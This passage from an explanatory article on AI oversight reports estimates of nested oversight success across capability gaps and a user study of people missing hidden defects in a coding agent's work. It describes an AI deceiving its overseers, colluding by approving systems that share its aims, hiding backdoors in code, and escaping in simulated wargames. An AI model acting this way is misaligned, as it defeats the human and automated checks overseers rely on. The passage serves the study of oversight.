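To estimate real values, the researchers had language models play four games and used ratings from a public chatbot ranking as a measure of general ability. They then calculated how often the best possible chain would succeed across a gap of 400 points:

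| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success of the best chain |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one player who is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice hidden behaviour that a model added to a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

A debate judge who guesses is right half the time, so the debate result is less impressive than it looks next to the others. In general, success fell further as the gap grew. In three of the games, the overseer's skill rose faster with general ability than the other side's did, so longer chains became the better choice for larger gaps. In Backdoor Code, the other side's skill rose faster, so two steps were best for a limited range of gaps and one was better beyond that.

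These estimates use models from 2025 or earlier, which played roles the researchers gave them. The experiments tested only single steps, and the calculation assumes that the steps are independent. But a system that deceives its overseer could also deceive the layers above by approving systems that share its aims. No layer beyond that point would be trustworthy, even though each overseer would report success.

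### The person at the top

In most of these arrangements, the last reader is a person. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people notice defects in a coding agent's work. Each of the 36 participants used an agent for six short programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't catch. The instructions had told participants that these tests covered only basic functions.

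Participants left 43 of 71 such defects unresolved. In 34 of these cases, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Seeing their results halfway through the session didn't make their confidence noticeably more accurate, although they resolved more defects afterwards.

In 65 of the 71 cases, they did more to check the code than run the supplied tests, but in 23 of these their checks were only general, such as rerunning the given example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 35 cases, they produced evidence that could have revealed the defect, but in five of those they didn't realise what it meant.

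In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds. A test with a cancelled charge wouldn't have revealed the mistake. To find it, the participant had to think of entering a charge and an equal refund, and notice that the balance wasn't zero.

These participants could read all the code, and each task involved only one function. An engineer who sees one page about 5,000 steps has much less chance of finding the decisive evidence herself. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that future tools could point out untested requirements and explain what a passing test establishes, but they haven't tried this. A report from a stack of monitors could similarly list the steps no model has read and the questions no model has checked.

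Such a list might also help keep the reader alert. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task the agent had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when there was a successful task in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But if an agent usually behaves well, the engineer will read many clean reports in a row before a defect occurs.
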